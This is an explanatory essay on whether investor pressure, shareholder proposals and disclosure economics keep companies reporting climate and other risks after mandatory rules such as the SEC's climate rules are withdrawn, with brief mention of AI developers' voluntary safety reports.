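# Investor Pressure and Voluntary Disclosure When Mandatory Rules Are Absent

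## Disclosure rules, voluntary reporting and the investors who ask for it

Companies publish information about the social and environmental risks of their business, such as greenhouse gas emissions, pay gaps and the origin of their minerals. They publish some of it because a law requires it and some because investors, customers or campaigners ask for it. When a legislature repeals such a law or a regulator stops enforcing it, investors may still ask for the information. Is that enough to keep companies reporting?

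In May 2026 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which decides what listed companies must tell investors, proposed to withdraw the climate reporting rules it had adopted two years earlier. In *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026), the SEC says it expects a "market-driven flow of information" to continue, since investors often want more than the law requires and companies may supply it to attract the shareholders they prefer. *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate Disclosure Rules* (2026), a commentary in the National Law Review, makes much the same forecast. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *SEC Climate Rescission* (2026) argues that if courts accept the SEC's new reading of its own powers, the agency will struggle to require reports on any emerging risk, climate-related or otherwise, that is not closely tied to financial information.

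AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish two main kinds of safety report. A safety framework sets out the dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A system card is released with a model and covers the model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. Laws now require part of this reporting, and developers do the rest voluntarily.

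### Who owns the shares and who votes them

People save for a pension, a house or a child's education, and institutions invest the money for them. FCLTGlobal's *Beyond the Blame Game* (2024) calls this the global investment value chain. An asset owner is a pension fund, sovereign wealth fund, endowment or insurer that holds capital for these beneficiaries. Many asset owners hire an asset manager, a firm that buys shares for many clients and usually votes those shares too.

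Those votes, cast at a company's annual meeting, are the formal source of investors' power, but fund managers mostly control them. Even the biggest British pension funds delegate investment choices to a manager (Oxford Law Blogs, 2017). The manager may have two or five people working on corporate governance, who send a standard voting policy as instructions to a proxy adviser, a firm that advises institutional investors on how to vote (usually Institutional Shareholder Services or Glass Lewis). In a pooled fund, where many clients' money buys one portfolio, the clients have traditionally had to accept the manager's vote. LSE researchers describe a newer arrangement, pass-through voting, that gives the asset owner a more direct say. Gomtsyan and Gosling (2026) see risks in it for the manager's oversight of companies. They expect it to help mainly where clients disagree sharply with one another,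 where the manager does not market itself on combining voting with meetings with companies, and where owners use it selectively.

The British Taskforce on Pension Scheme Voting Implementation found that few asset owners had set a voting policy and that many relied on their fund managers' policies, which were often poor.

Institutions also do not vote all the shares they hold. According to *Optional Shareholder Voting* (2026), most US institutional investors are not mutual funds, and most of the investors outside that category have no fiduciary duty to vote, so they vote when it suits their strategy. Institutions that do vote cast votes for only 77% of the shares they report owning, on average, because their contracts with clients determine who can vote the shares in each account, as *Institutional Ownership Overstates Voting Power* (2026) documents. The total assets that an investor group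 announces therefore probably overstate its members' voting power.

Investors have several ways to ask for a report. In engagement, an investor keeps its holding in a company and presses it through meetings and letters. An investor coalition is a group of institutions that make the same request of companies through a joint letter, questionnaire or campaign. In asset-owner due diligence, the owner questions a manager, fund or company before and during the investment, and a manager who wants the mandate has to get answers. A shareholder proposal is a resolution that a shareholder puts to a vote at the annual meeting. In the United States it usually does not bind the company, though companies can feel pressure to take it seriously (Attanayake, 2026, *SEC Move Would Make it Harder for Shareholders to Push Companies*).

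This last channel may narrow. In September 2026, the SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) proposed dropping the federal rule that lets a qualifying shareholder place a proposal in the company's own voting papers. Unless state law or the company's bylaws gave the same right, a shareholder would generally have to prepare and send separate papers to win votes, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule*. The SEC is therefore relying on investor demand to replace one of its rules while proposing to remove another that helps investors press that demand.

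The largest funds have one reason to care about a risk that a company imposes on outsiders: they are universal owners, investors so diversified that harm one company does to the economy causes losses on their other holdings. But investors do not all want the same thing. *Asset Owners vs. Asset Managers* (Morrison, 2026) reports on an analysis of 4.57 million votes by 464 institutions between July 2024 and June 2025, which found notable differences between how owners and managers voted on several kinds of proposal. On climate reporting, *SEC Formally Proposes Rescinding Climate Disclosure Rule, Deepening Retreat From Investor Protection* (Sierra Club, 2026) cites a count by Ceres, a sustainability non-profit, showing that hundreds of institutional investors commented on the federal rule, nearly all in favour of standardized disclosure. The SEC answers that the investors who would use the information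 are a subgroup, while every shareholder bears the cost of producing it. These points can both be true, because people who write to a regulator are a self-selected sample. A request from a large minority of shareholders can still persuade a company to act.

### What the law was doing at the time

How much credit investors deserve for a report depends on the legal situation in which the company published it.

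Companies choose whether to report where no rule has ever required it, so if they start publishing soon after an investor coalition writes to them, that is fairly clean evidence of investor influence. Investors may want the report just as much when a rule is in force, but it is then impossible to see what effect they have. For example, 24 US states and the District of Columbia require larger insurers to answer a survey on climate risk, and 1,700 companies answered for 2023. That number doesn't show how many would have answered a pension fund's request without the rule.

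A rule can also stay on the books without being enforced. California has two climate reporting laws, and in November 2025 a federal appeals court blocked enforcement of the one on financial risk while letting the one on emissions go ahead. A company that reports under the blocked law anyway may be doing so in case the court lifts the order, rather than to please shareholders. Finally, a rule may expire, be repealed or be struck down in court. From here on, a "lapse" means the point at which a reporting duty ends in one of these ways or the authorities stop enforcing it. The distinction matters because an agency can resume enforcing an existing rule without passing a new one.

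The SEC's climate rules are an awkward example of a withdrawn mandate because no company has ever had to file under them. The Commission adopted them in March 2024, suspended them less than a month later when opponents sued, and never let them take effect. If companies keep publishing climate reports after the withdrawal, they will be continuing what they already did voluntarily.

### The duties that remain after a repeal

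When a specific disclosure rule is repealed, the general law of securities disclosure still applies. It is based on materiality. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would find it important in deciding to buy or sell, a standard the US Supreme Court set in *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988). The SEC's standing rules require a listed company to describe its business, its material lawsuits, the main factors that make its shares risky, and management's view of its finances and prospects. A climate risk, or a dam in danger of collapse, belongs in those passages if it is material to that company. Without the specific rule, however, there is no fixed list of items to disclose, and the company initially decides what is material and how to present it.

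Companies also remain liable for false statements. Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act and the SEC's Rule 10b-5 forbid untrue or misleading statements of material fact in connection with the purchase or sale of any security, whether or not a rule required the company to speak. The standard example is the Brazilian mining company Vale, whose Brumadinho dam collapsed in January 2019 and killed 270 people. The SEC alleged that Vale had manipulated safety audits and obtained fraudulent stability certificates while assuring investors that its dams were sound. Cooley PubCo's *Sustainability reports not liability free* (2023) stresses that many of those assurances appeared in sustainability reports as well as in securities filings. Claims Journal's *Brazilian Miner Vale to Pay $56 Million* (2023) reports that Vale agreed to pay about $56 million without admitting or denying the charges.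 Mark Cave, an SEC enforcement official, said the case showed the interplay between a company's sustainability reports and its duties under securities law. The SEC brought the case only after a catastrophe, though, and at a time when it was keen on such cases, having set up a task force on climate and sustainability disclosure in 2021.

A company is less exposed to investor lawsuits if it says nothing about a risk than if it tells a half-truth. Moab Partners, an investor, sued Macquarie Infrastructure for concealing how IMO 2020, an international rule on shipping fuel, would affect one of its subsidiaries. According to Justia's case summary, *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the relevant part of Rule 10b-5 covers half-truths but not pure omissions. A private plaintiff must therefore identify a statement that the omission made misleading.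 The SEC can still prosecute a company for omitting information its rules require, according to the syllabus of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab*, but it loses that basis for prosecution when it repeals the requirement.

A company that publishes a voluntary report takes on legal risk for each material claim, while a company that stays silent on a subject no rule covers takes on very little. That risk protects readers from the worst fabrications, but it also gives a cautious general counsel a reason to drop the report or make it vaguer. The risk is smaller than under a mandate, because statements in official filings attract further liability that a report on a company's website may escape. The SEC acknowledges that this extra liability could make the information in filings more reliable.

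### How to tell whether reporting survived

Four measures make it possible to compare episodes as different as US reporting on business in Burma and British pay-gap figures.

Coverage is the share of companies in a fixed group that publish the information at all. With no federal climate rule in effect, SEC staff matched 5,391 registered companies to a commercial database and found that 23% disclosed their direct emissions or those from the electricity they buy for fiscal 2023, up from 21% a year earlier. The share was 55% among the largest class of filers and 1% among small and newly public companies. A different count, which the SEC also cites, puts disclosure among the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, above 90% in 2024. Because the choice of group can make voluntary reporting look rare or nearly universal, the useful figure after a rule lapses is the change in coverage within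 the same set of companies.

Content means how much of the information the rule required is still in the report, and in what detail. Content can decline even if coverage does not. About 47% of annual reports filed with the SEC in 2024 and 2025 contained at least one phrase such as "climate change" or "greenhouse gas", but the staff who counted them cautioned that the method does not capture depth or quality. A report with one boilerplate sentence counts the same as one with an audited emissions table.

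Reports are comparable if a reader can set one company's beside another's. A rule can impose common definitions, units and baseline years, while voluntary reporters choose their own. The SEC doubts that its 2024 rules would have made reports much more comparable, since companies would still have picked their own boundaries and estimation methods for emissions. That is a fair criticism of the rules, but it does not show that free choice would do better. Private standards might, and the National Law Review commentary recommends those of the International Sustainability Standards Board, which writes global reporting standards for investors. Those standards have competitors, though, and one survey from January 2024 listed 16 separate frameworks, some of them regulatory.

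Assurance is an outside party's check that what a company reports is true and complete. The SEC estimated that limited assurance for emissions figures, a light review, would cost each company $52,685 a year, and that reasonable assurance, which is closer to a financial audit, would cost $158,055. Voluntary assurance is common among big companies. Of the S&P 500 companies that reported sustainability information in 2023, 73% obtained some assurance. In a broader set of companies listed on the two main New York exchanges, only 19% disclosed any for 2024. These counts can include companies that had only a single number in a long report assured.

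### Other reasons a report might continue

If coverage stays the same after a disclosure rule lapses, investors may be the reason, but at least four other causes would have the same result, for a while anyway.

Some companies may still report emissions after a disclosure rule is dropped because they have already done much of the work. The SEC estimated that its emissions requirement would cost a company $159,492 to set up and $70,176 in each later year. A company that has paid the setup cost and collected most of the year's data when the rule is dropped may as well publish. If this is why companies report, fewer should do so after a cycle or two, so widespread reporting in the first year is weak evidence that voluntary disclosure will last.

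Rules elsewhere may require the same information. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) tells companies with exposure to California or the European Union that they must maintain their climate reporting capabilities, even though California's requirements are still changing and the European Commission proposed to cut the number of companies under its rules by roughly 80%. Looking at companies with no business in either place would help check whether these rules explain disclosure, but few large companies qualify.

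Companies may also keep reporting because they expect the rule to come back. The SEC adopted its climate rules by three votes to two, and a year later, under new leadership, it voted to stop defending them in court. After seeing one reversal, a board may consider another possible and decide that keeping a small reporting team is cheaper than rebuilding it. This motive is hard to observe because companies seldom announce it, but it should weaken when a repeal becomes difficult to undo, for instance after a court rules that the agency never had the power to make the rule.

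Customers and campaign groups also want companies to report. A large customer may ask its suppliers for emissions data to complete its own accounts, and a campaign group may publish a list of companies that refuse to disclose. Researchers can partly detect the influence of customers, because suppliers to a demanding buyer should keep reporting when similar firms without one stop. The influence of campaign groups is harder to separate from that of investors, because a campaign group can buy shares and, once it qualifies, file its own shareholder proposal.

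## Why a company discloses when it may stay silent

Some companies might disclose information even if no investor, customer or campaigner asked them to. Economists set out the argument for this around 1980, and it is based on what people infer from a company's silence. If the argument held without exceptions, repealing a disclosure rule would change almost nothing.

### The unravelling argument

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses a box of apples to explain why a seller discloses when he may stay silent. Buyers know the box holds at most 100 apples. The seller knows the exact number and may say as little as he likes, but he may not lie. If he says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have said "at least three" and got a better price. If he says "at least six", they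 should conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven". Buyers therefore pay only for the smallest number consistent with what he says, so the seller does best to state the true number.

Suppose mining companies' dams vary in safety and investors know only the average. The company with the safest dam publishes its inspection results because it is worth more than the average. That lowers the average among the companies still silent, so the next-safest publishes too, and so on until only the company with the worst dam has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who can report or conceal each piece of data about his product but cannot misreport any. The buyer's best policy is "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything he withholds is bad,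 and the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

Grossman asks what a law requiring particular disclosures adds to a law against lying. The anti-fraud rules that survive a repeal therefore matter a good deal, because without them the seller could falsely claim to have 100 apples. The SEC's forecast that the market will lead companies to keep disclosing climate information resembles this argument, though the agency puts more weight on companies' wish to attract shareholders.

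### Why some companies stay silent anyway

Disclosure usually costs a company something, whether the expense of collecting and checking figures, a higher risk of lawsuits, or information given to competitors. Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that even a fixed cost can stop the unravelling partway, because a company only slightly better than the silent group gains too little by separating itself. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) applies the idea to how old a company's information is. In its model, companies pay to certify fresh observations and stay silent when their observations are sufficiently stale.

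*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows that full disclosure can survive moderate costs if very bad outcomes are common enough. Investors then see silent companies as so risky that companies will bear the cost of disclosing to avoid being grouped with them. This is encouraging for disclosure about disasters, but it works only if investors consider possible disasters when they value a silent company.

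Investors may also be unsure whether a silent company has anything to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without affecting future earnings. One explanation in later literature is that investors cannot distinguish a silent company with bad figures from one with no figures. Jung and Kwon (1988) analyse this case in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*.

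Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, publishing is free, and a share u of companies has no figures. The silent group then contains these uninformed companies, whose quality averages 50, and informed companies whose quality is below some cut-off. An informed company publishes when its quality is above the silent group's average, so the cut-off equals that average, which works out to 100√u/(1 + √u). If one company in five has no figures, the others hide results below about 31. If one in a hundred has none, the others still hide results below about 9.

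Repealing a reporting rule is worrying partly because the rule forces companies to measure as well as publish. Without it, a company may stop measuring, so investors can no longer assume that a silent company is hiding something. They may still learn bad news about the company from a journalist or an accident. Jung and Kwon describe managers who then release what they had been holding back, to show that things are less bad than feared.

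Some claims are hard to check. In Grossman's examples, a buyer can check the weight a diamond seller states, but a doctor who calls himself the best ulcer specialist in the world tells the patient very little. If sellers can't prove quality or offer a substitute for proof, good and bad ones get the same price. Grossman's substitute is a warranty, under which the seller pays if the product fails. Assurance matters because a company that calls its risk controls "robust" gives investors neither a claim they can check nor a warranty.

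Even when facts can be checked, a company can choose which ones to report. Milgrom's result assumes that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He also considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the many available facts. In that case, the salesman reports the most favourable ones. A sophisticated buyer allows for this selection, but selective reports are still hard to compare.

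The last weakness is that audiences may misread silence. In the laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), one player could reveal information to another or withhold it. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not sceptical enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback, and senders' beliefs about how receivers would react were accurate on average. Professional investors may do better than laboratory subjects, but experience in ordinary markets is only a partial answer, because an investor who misjudges silence about a rare catastrophe may wait decades for feedback.

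### A worked example

The following numbers are made up for illustration. Company quality, such as how well a company controls some hazard, is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Investors who know a company's quality value the company at that number. Publishing a report costs c. A silent company faces a penalty p from investors, who may vote against its directors or make its next fundraising harder, and an expected legal penalty f. Only investors holding a share s of capital react to the report. The others value the company the same whether it reports or not.

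Let t be the quality of the company that is exactly indifferent between reporting and silence. Every company below t is silent, so the silent group averages t/2, and the investors who pay attention value a silent company at t/2. If the indifferent company reports, those investors raise their valuation from t/2 to t, a gain of t/2. Because they hold only a share s of the capital, the company's overall value rises by st/2. It also escapes p and f, and it pays c. Setting benefit equal to cost gives

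st/2 + p + f = c, and therefore t = 2(c − p − f)/s.

Companies below t stay silent. If the combined penalties match or exceed the cost, t is zero or less and every company reports. If t is 100 or more, none does. With no penalties and every investor paying attention, t is 2c, which agrees with the general equation that Bertomeu and colleagues derive for the value of a silent company. They treat a penalty for silence as a negative cost of disclosure, as this example does.

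With c = 10, the share of companies that stay silent is as follows.

| | All capital reacts (s = 1) | A quarter of capital reacts (s = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Law and investor pressure (p = 5, f = 5) | 0% | 0% |
| Investor pressure only (p = 5, f = 0) | 10% | 40% |
| Neither (p = 0, f = 0) | 20% | 80% |

The two columns are identical while the law is in force, so an observer who sees every company reporting cannot tell whether investors are paying attention until the law is repealed. To keep every company reporting after repeal, investors would have to double their penalty from 5 to 10. For each point below 10, 2% of companies stop reporting if all capital reacts, and 8% stop if only a quarter does. Direct pressure therefore matters most where the share price responds least. In *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye finds a similar pattern with a different model, in which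 the threshold below which a firm withholds information falls as investors become more likely to know whether the firm has any.

The companies that stop reporting are the worst at controlling the hazard. If 40% stop, coverage is still 60%, but the remaining companies have an average score of 70, compared with 50 for the whole group. Someone who reads only the published reports would think the hazard is much better controlled than it is. Even a 10% fall in coverage could remove the companies that the rule was meant to expose.

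That conclusion depends on every company facing the same cost, which is the least realistic part of the example. When Bertomeu and colleagues fitted their model to managers' earnings forecasts, they found high average costs that differed widely between firms, and many forecasts containing bad news. Some bad companies therefore disclose, while some good ones do not. Very good companies may also have other reasons to stay silent. Bond and Zeng (2018) cite research on restaurants in which the highest-rated ones did not post their hygiene ratings, while fairly good ones did so to stand out from those below. Disclosure costs could also make matters worse than the example suggests if the companies with the most dangerous operations have the most to fear from lawsuits. After a repeal, investors have reason to examine a silent company more closely, but they will sometimes be wrong if they treat its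 silence as proof of bad news.

### The threat of a law

A company may disclose information because it hopes to avoid regulation. Reid and Toffel (2009) studied which large US companies disclosed their climate strategies to the Carbon Disclosure Project, which sends companies a questionnaire on behalf of investors. Companies were more likely to disclose if a state threatened to regulate their industry, and also if it threatened to regulate other industries. Shareholder resolutions were also associated with more disclosure. The study is observational, so a general rise in public concern could explain some of these results, but the finding about threats is consistent with companies' incentive to avoid regulation.

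In 2000, Thomas Lyon, John Maxwell and Steven Hackett modelled how an industry can gain by acting voluntarily to prevent legislation. Campaigners have to spend time and money to get a law passed, so an industry can volunteer just enough to make the effort not worthwhile, and still do less than the law would have required. The strategy works best where a few large companies dominate. In an industry of many small companies, one company's report hardly changes the odds of legislation, and each would rather leave the volunteering to the others.

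In the worked example, suppose that avoiding a future law is worth 3 to each company that reports. With the old law gone, investor pressure at 5, and a quarter of capital reacting, the threat of a new law lowers the share of silent companies from 40% to 16%. If the threat disappears, the share returns to 40%, even though nothing about the investors has changed. The same effect complicates the evidence from the late 2000s, when federal climate legislation looked plausible in the United States. Companies that agreed to investors' disclosure requests then had another reason to do so, and the same requests might produce less disclosure when no law is expected.

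### Why reports may outlast the rule

The cost c is lower for a company that already has the reporting systems. If setup accounts for 6 of the 10 points in the example, a company that complied with the old rule now faces a cost of 4. Investor pressure of 5 exceeds that cost, so every such company keeps reporting even without the law. If the pressure also stops and a quarter of capital reacts, 32% of these companies stop reporting, compared with 80% at the full cost of 10.

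This advantage fades with time, and it doesn't extend to companies that list after the repeal, because they have never paid to set anything up. Disclosure should therefore decline first among newly listed companies, and a study that follows only the companies the old rule covered will miss that decline.

How investors interpret a company's silence depends on what its peers disclose. If nearly every competitor publishes a figure, investors can reasonably assume that the remaining company could produce one. A company that published for years and then stopped has even less excuse, since investors know it had the figures recently. This pressure can keep companies reporting for a time, but it can also weaken as companies stop. In the worked example, the silent group averages 5 when a tenth of companies are silent and 40 when four-fifths are. As more companies with respectable figures stop reporting,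 silence looks less like an admission of poor results, which makes it easier for the next company to stop.

Repeal may also affect information that the rule never required. In Dye's theory (1986, *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*), changes in reporting requirements alter what managers volunteer. If a company explains a figure because it has to report it, it could stop giving the explanation once the requirement is repealed.

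### Why investors may press too little

The example so far has taken investor pressure as given, but investors have little incentive to apply it. Suppose that pressing a company for a report costs $200,000 in staff time and legal fees, and that the report would be worth $5 million to shareholders as a whole. A fund with 1% of the shares would gain only $50,000, so it leaves the job to someone else, even though the total benefit is 25 times the cost. A fund would need 4% of the shares to break even acting alone.

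The economic case for an investor coalition is that its members share the bill. If 20 funds with 1% each do so, each pays $10,000 for its $50,000 gain. But a fund that stays out still gains $50,000 and pays nothing. A coalition can reduce this free riding by making membership cheap or by embarrassing funds that stay out, but it may then attract many members who sign letters and few who do any expensive work.

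Asset managers have even less incentive to press for disclosure, because most of the gain belongs to their clients. A manager that charges 0.1% of assets a year and adds $200,000 to its clients' holdings raises its annual fee income by $200. Competing managers who own the same shares also benefit, so the effort doesn't improve the manager's ranking against them. The largest managers hold stakes well above the 4% in this example, but a larger stake alone will not make them press companies to disclose.

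The effect of investor pressure also depends on which companies it targets. In *Greenwash*, Lyon and Maxwell (2011) modelled a campaign group that audits companies and punishes those that publicize successes while hiding failures. Under some conditions, companies respond by disclosing less. An investor who attacks every flawed report but ignores companies that publish nothing could have the same effect. In the worked example, that investor raises c without changing p.

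### The universal owner's reasons

The best answer to the free-riding problem is that the biggest funds have far more at stake than their shares in one company. Suppose a report leads a company to spend $50 million on preventing harm that would have cost other listed companies $500 million. An investor who owns 1% of that company and nothing else loses $500,000. A universal owner with 1% of every company gains a net $4.5 million, far more than the $200,000 cost of pressing for the report. Such an owner has reason to ask for the report even when the company's other shareholders would be better off without it.

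The arithmetic is sound, but each universal owner still has reason to hope that another will pay, although the larger gain makes it more likely that one of them will. The calculation also depends on the report changing what the company does and on the fund being able to estimate the harm. A fund can at least start from existing studies for pollution, but it may have no credible estimate to show its trustees for a hazard with little record of losses, such as a dangerous AI model.

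Often, there is also no single fund that owns the whole market. An asset manager may hold the whole market across all its products, but it manages each client's money separately, and a client in an energy fund did not agree to lose money for the benefit of clients in other funds. The company's directors also do not work for the benefit of shareholders' other investments. They may refuse a request that makes sense only to shareholders with large holdings elsewhere, and a founder with most of the votes can back them.

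Finally, some of the harm companies cause doesn't reduce the value of an investor's portfolio. A dam collapse that kills villagers and ruins small farms may hardly affect other listed companies, and some harms are profitable for other companies in the portfolio. A universal owner acting only in its financial interest would press companies to disclose risks to the market as a whole, but might ignore risks that fall almost entirely on people outside it. A legislature may have written the disclosure rule with those people in mind.

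## How investor coalitions ask for disclosure and press for it

An investor coalition usually starts by writing to companies to ask for disclosure, and presses harder only on those that refuse. Each further step requires more from members, so fewer take part.

### The request and the list of targets

The organisers first decide what to ask for. They can easily see who has complied if they ask for something specific, such as the location and condition of every dam a mining company owns, whereas almost any document would satisfy a request for "a report on climate strategy".

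Coalitions then choose which companies to approach. Climate Action 100+, which investors launched in December 2017, began with about 100 of the highest-emitting listed companies, a list short enough for investors to learn each company's business and argue with its managers. CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project, sends a standard questionnaire to thousands of companies, so readers can compare their figures and see which companies differ from others in their industry.

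A secretariat funded by members or donors carries out most of the work at this stage. A fund that signs on needs only a little staff time and a legal check. Responding costs a company little if it already has the figures, but a company that has never collected them must first pay to set up the reporting.

If a company doesn't answer, the coalition can publish its name. This takes investors little effort, and it hurts a company most when its peers have answered. CDP also runs a yearly campaign in which investors write again to companies that ignored the questionnaire, and it reports that the companies they contact are more than twice as likely to disclose as the others. That ratio probably overstates the effect of the letters, because investors choose which companies to contact and have reason to pick the ones that might agree.

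### Meetings with management

When a company still refuses to disclose, a coalition often appoints a lead investor to hold the meetings while other members sign on in support. In *Coordinated Engagements*, Elroy Dimson, Oğuzhan Karakaş and Xi Li studied campaigns run this way through the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), a UN-backed investor network, and found the arrangement effective. An investor was more likely to lead if it had more at stake in the company and if the company was in its own country. This eases the free-riding problem, since the investors with more to gain tend to do the expensive work.

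Investors' requests can have a low success rate. *Active Ownership* (2015) examined 2,152 approaches that one large manager made to 613 US companies between 1999 and 2009 on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters. The manager succeeded in 18% of them, and a success took about a year and a half on average. Share prices rose after the successes and did not fall after the failures. However, the manager chose its targets and may have succeeded mostly at companies that were already improving, so its approaches may not have caused the rise.

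An investor therefore pays for more than a year of staff time and has a high chance of getting nothing in return. The company spends some of its executives' time, and its managers may make promises that investors later hold them to.

### A shareholder proposal

In the United States, an investor who cannot persuade a company in meetings can file a shareholder proposal under the SEC's Rule 14a-8. The SEC adopted the rule in 1942 after concluding that the papers a company sends out before a vote would mislead shareholders if they left out proposals that management knew about (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Since amendments in 2020, a shareholder qualifies by holding at least $2,000 of stock for three years, $15,000 for two or $25,000 for one.

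Filing a proposal costs shareholders little because the company prints and distributes it. In the late 1990s, companies told the SEC that they spent about $37,000 on average deciding whether to include a proposal, and about $50,000 printing and distributing it and counting the votes. Felicetti (2026), in *The Fortunate Demise of SEC Staff Legal Bulletin No. 14L*, criticises 2021 guidance that made environmental and social proposals harder to exclude. He estimates that the resulting surge cost companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of US shares, an extra $23.3 million between 2022 and 2024, which averages about $2,600 per company per year. Large, well-known companies bear much more. Amazon receives about 20 proposals a year, according to Westcott (2026), in *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review*.

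Many proposals have their effect before anyone votes. Proponents are known to have withdrawn a quarter of the environmental and social proposals they filed for 2026, often because the company had agreed to act. At BJ's Wholesale Club, the investment firm Trillium threatened to solicit votes itself for its greenhouse gas proposal and several governance proposals. The company kept the greenhouse gas proposal on the ballot, the proxy adviser Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) recommended voting for it, and Trillium withdrew the proposal before the meeting. Westcott thinks the two sides probably reached an agreement. Vote counts leave out campaigns like this one, which may be the most successful.

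A shareholder proposal can influence a board without passing. The highest support for an environmental or social proposal in the first half of 2026 was 47.1%, for one on greenhouse gas emissions reporting at the homebuilder NVR. ISS backed that proposal and three others on emissions, after backing no climate proposals in 2025. Most of these proposals made modest requests, such as disclosing emissions or any plans to cut them. A coalition is therefore more likely to win support if it asks only for information than if it also asks for a target.

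### Voting against directors and selling the shares

Investors can also vote against the directors they hold responsible. Casting the vote takes no extra effort, but organising others to do the same takes work and can strain relations with management. Directors rarely lose their seats, so the main effect on them is embarrassment.

The 2026 results suggest that few investors will vote against a director over an unanswered request. John Chevedden, an individual investor who files hundreds of proposals, urged votes against 20 governance committee chairs whose companies had excluded his proposals, and most of the chairs received over 90% support. Opposition was much higher where companies had restricted shareholders' right to sue. After several Texas companies adopted bylaws requiring a 3% stake to bring certain lawsuits, 57% of votes at Service Corp International and 39% at Southwest Airlines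 went against the chair of the governance committee.

An investor's last resort is to sell its shares. Economists call selling "exit" and pressing the company from inside "voice", after Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). An investor who sells pays trading fees and loses some diversification. The sale hurts the company only if the share price falls and stays down, which won't happen if other buyers step in. Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen, in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, estimate that divestment on its current scale raises companies' cost of capital too little to change their investment decisions.

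Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales compare the two methods in *Exit versus Voice* (2022). In their model, if most investors care even slightly about the harm a company does, voting produces the best outcome for society, because a shareholder deciding how to vote weighs the harm to everyone against a small loss on their own shares. Exit achieves this only if everyone cares a great deal. If most investors are purely selfish, exit works better than voting, though neither generally produces the best outcome.

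Voice has a further advantage over exit when investors want a report from a listed company. An investor that sells gives up its votes and its right to file proposals, and the buyer may not want the report. An index fund can't credibly threaten to sell because it has to hold every company in its index. Exit is more useful when a company needs new money, since an investor can then refuse to provide it until the company answers.

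### What the econometric studies found

*Shareholder activism and firms' voluntary disclosure of climate change risks* (Caroline Flammer, Michael Toffel and Kala Viswanathan, 2021) comes closest to testing whether these methods work without a mandate. The study covers S&P 500 companies between 2010 and 2016, and measures disclosure by companies' answers to CDP and activism by environmental shareholder proposals. Companies that received a proposal later disclosed more about their climate risks than comparable companies that did not. The effect was larger when an institution filed the proposal, and larger still when that institution was a long-term holder. Companies that disclosed after such activism also gained in market value.

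The study's main weakness is that proponents choose their targets. It overstates their influence if they pick companies that are about to disclose anyway, and understates it if they pick the most resistant ones. The sample also contains only very large US companies. The threat of regulation and the SEC's 2010 guidance on how its general disclosure rules applied to climate change may also account for some of the disclosure.

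In *Climate Risk Disclosure and Institutional Investors* (2023), Emirhan Ilhan, Philipp Krueger, Zacharias Sautner and Laura Starks surveyed institutional investors and found that 51% considered climate risk reporting as important as financial reporting, while almost a third considered it more important. Investors who answer a survey on climate risk are probably more interested in it than most. The researchers also examined shareholdings and found better climate disclosure at companies with more climate-conscious institutional owners. Causation could run the other way, because such investors may prefer to buy shares in companies that already disclose.

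To get around this, they used a French law that from 2016 required institutional investors to report how they handled climate risk. After the law, companies with more French institutional owners improved their disclosure more than other companies did. This is good evidence that investors can cause companies to disclose. But a law had created the extra demand, so the result is much better evidence of how investors pass a legal duty on to companies than of what they would ask for if no government required anything.

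Shira Cohen, Igor Kadach and Gaizka Ormazabal (2023), in *Institutional investors, climate disclosure, and carbon emissions*, also use CDP data, for companies in many countries. They link institutional ownership to companies' decisions to answer the questionnaire, and then examine what happens to emissions. Because the sample is international, the pattern is less likely to be specific to American shareholder proposals. Ownership is still not random, since institutions favour large, closely watched companies that would also face pressure to disclose from others.

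The three studies measure whether investor pressure leads companies to start disclosing or to disclose more. None of them covers the repeal of a disclosure rule, and a company deciding whether to stop disclosing has different costs. Their data also come from a period when large US asset managers were much freer to apply pressure than they are now.

### Getting a proposal onto the ballot

Companies may exclude a shareholder proposal on several grounds, such as that it concerns ordinary business. For decades, a company that wanted to do so would ask SEC staff for a "no-action" letter confirming that the staff would not recommend enforcement. How the staff interpreted the rule therefore determined which proposals shareholders could vote on.

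In February 2025, SEC staff withdrew the 2021 guidance that Felicetti criticises and gave companies more room to exclude shareholder proposals. Requests for no-action letters from Russell 3000 companies rose from 263 in 2024 to 366 in 2025, according to The Conference Board's *2026 Proxy Season Preview* (2026). In November 2025, the staff stopped ruling on most requests. A company could still get a letter of no objection by stating, without qualification, that it had a reasonable basis to exclude the proposal, according to Brasser's *SEC Upends No-Action Letter Review Process For 2026 Proxy Season* (2025). In August 2026, the staff stopped issuing those letters too.

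Companies excluded fewer shareholder proposals than many people expected. Westcott found that they excluded 22% in the first half of 2026, compared with 24% in 2025. The rate for environmental and social proposals was 18%. However, the number of proposals filed fell sharply. ESG Dive reports that shareholders filed 928 proposals of all kinds at Russell 3000 companies in 2024, 776 in 2025 and 622 in 2026. As You Sow, a campaign group that files many of them, attributes the decline to the 2025 guidance and to political polarisation over ESG. Some proponents have moved to private meetings instead.

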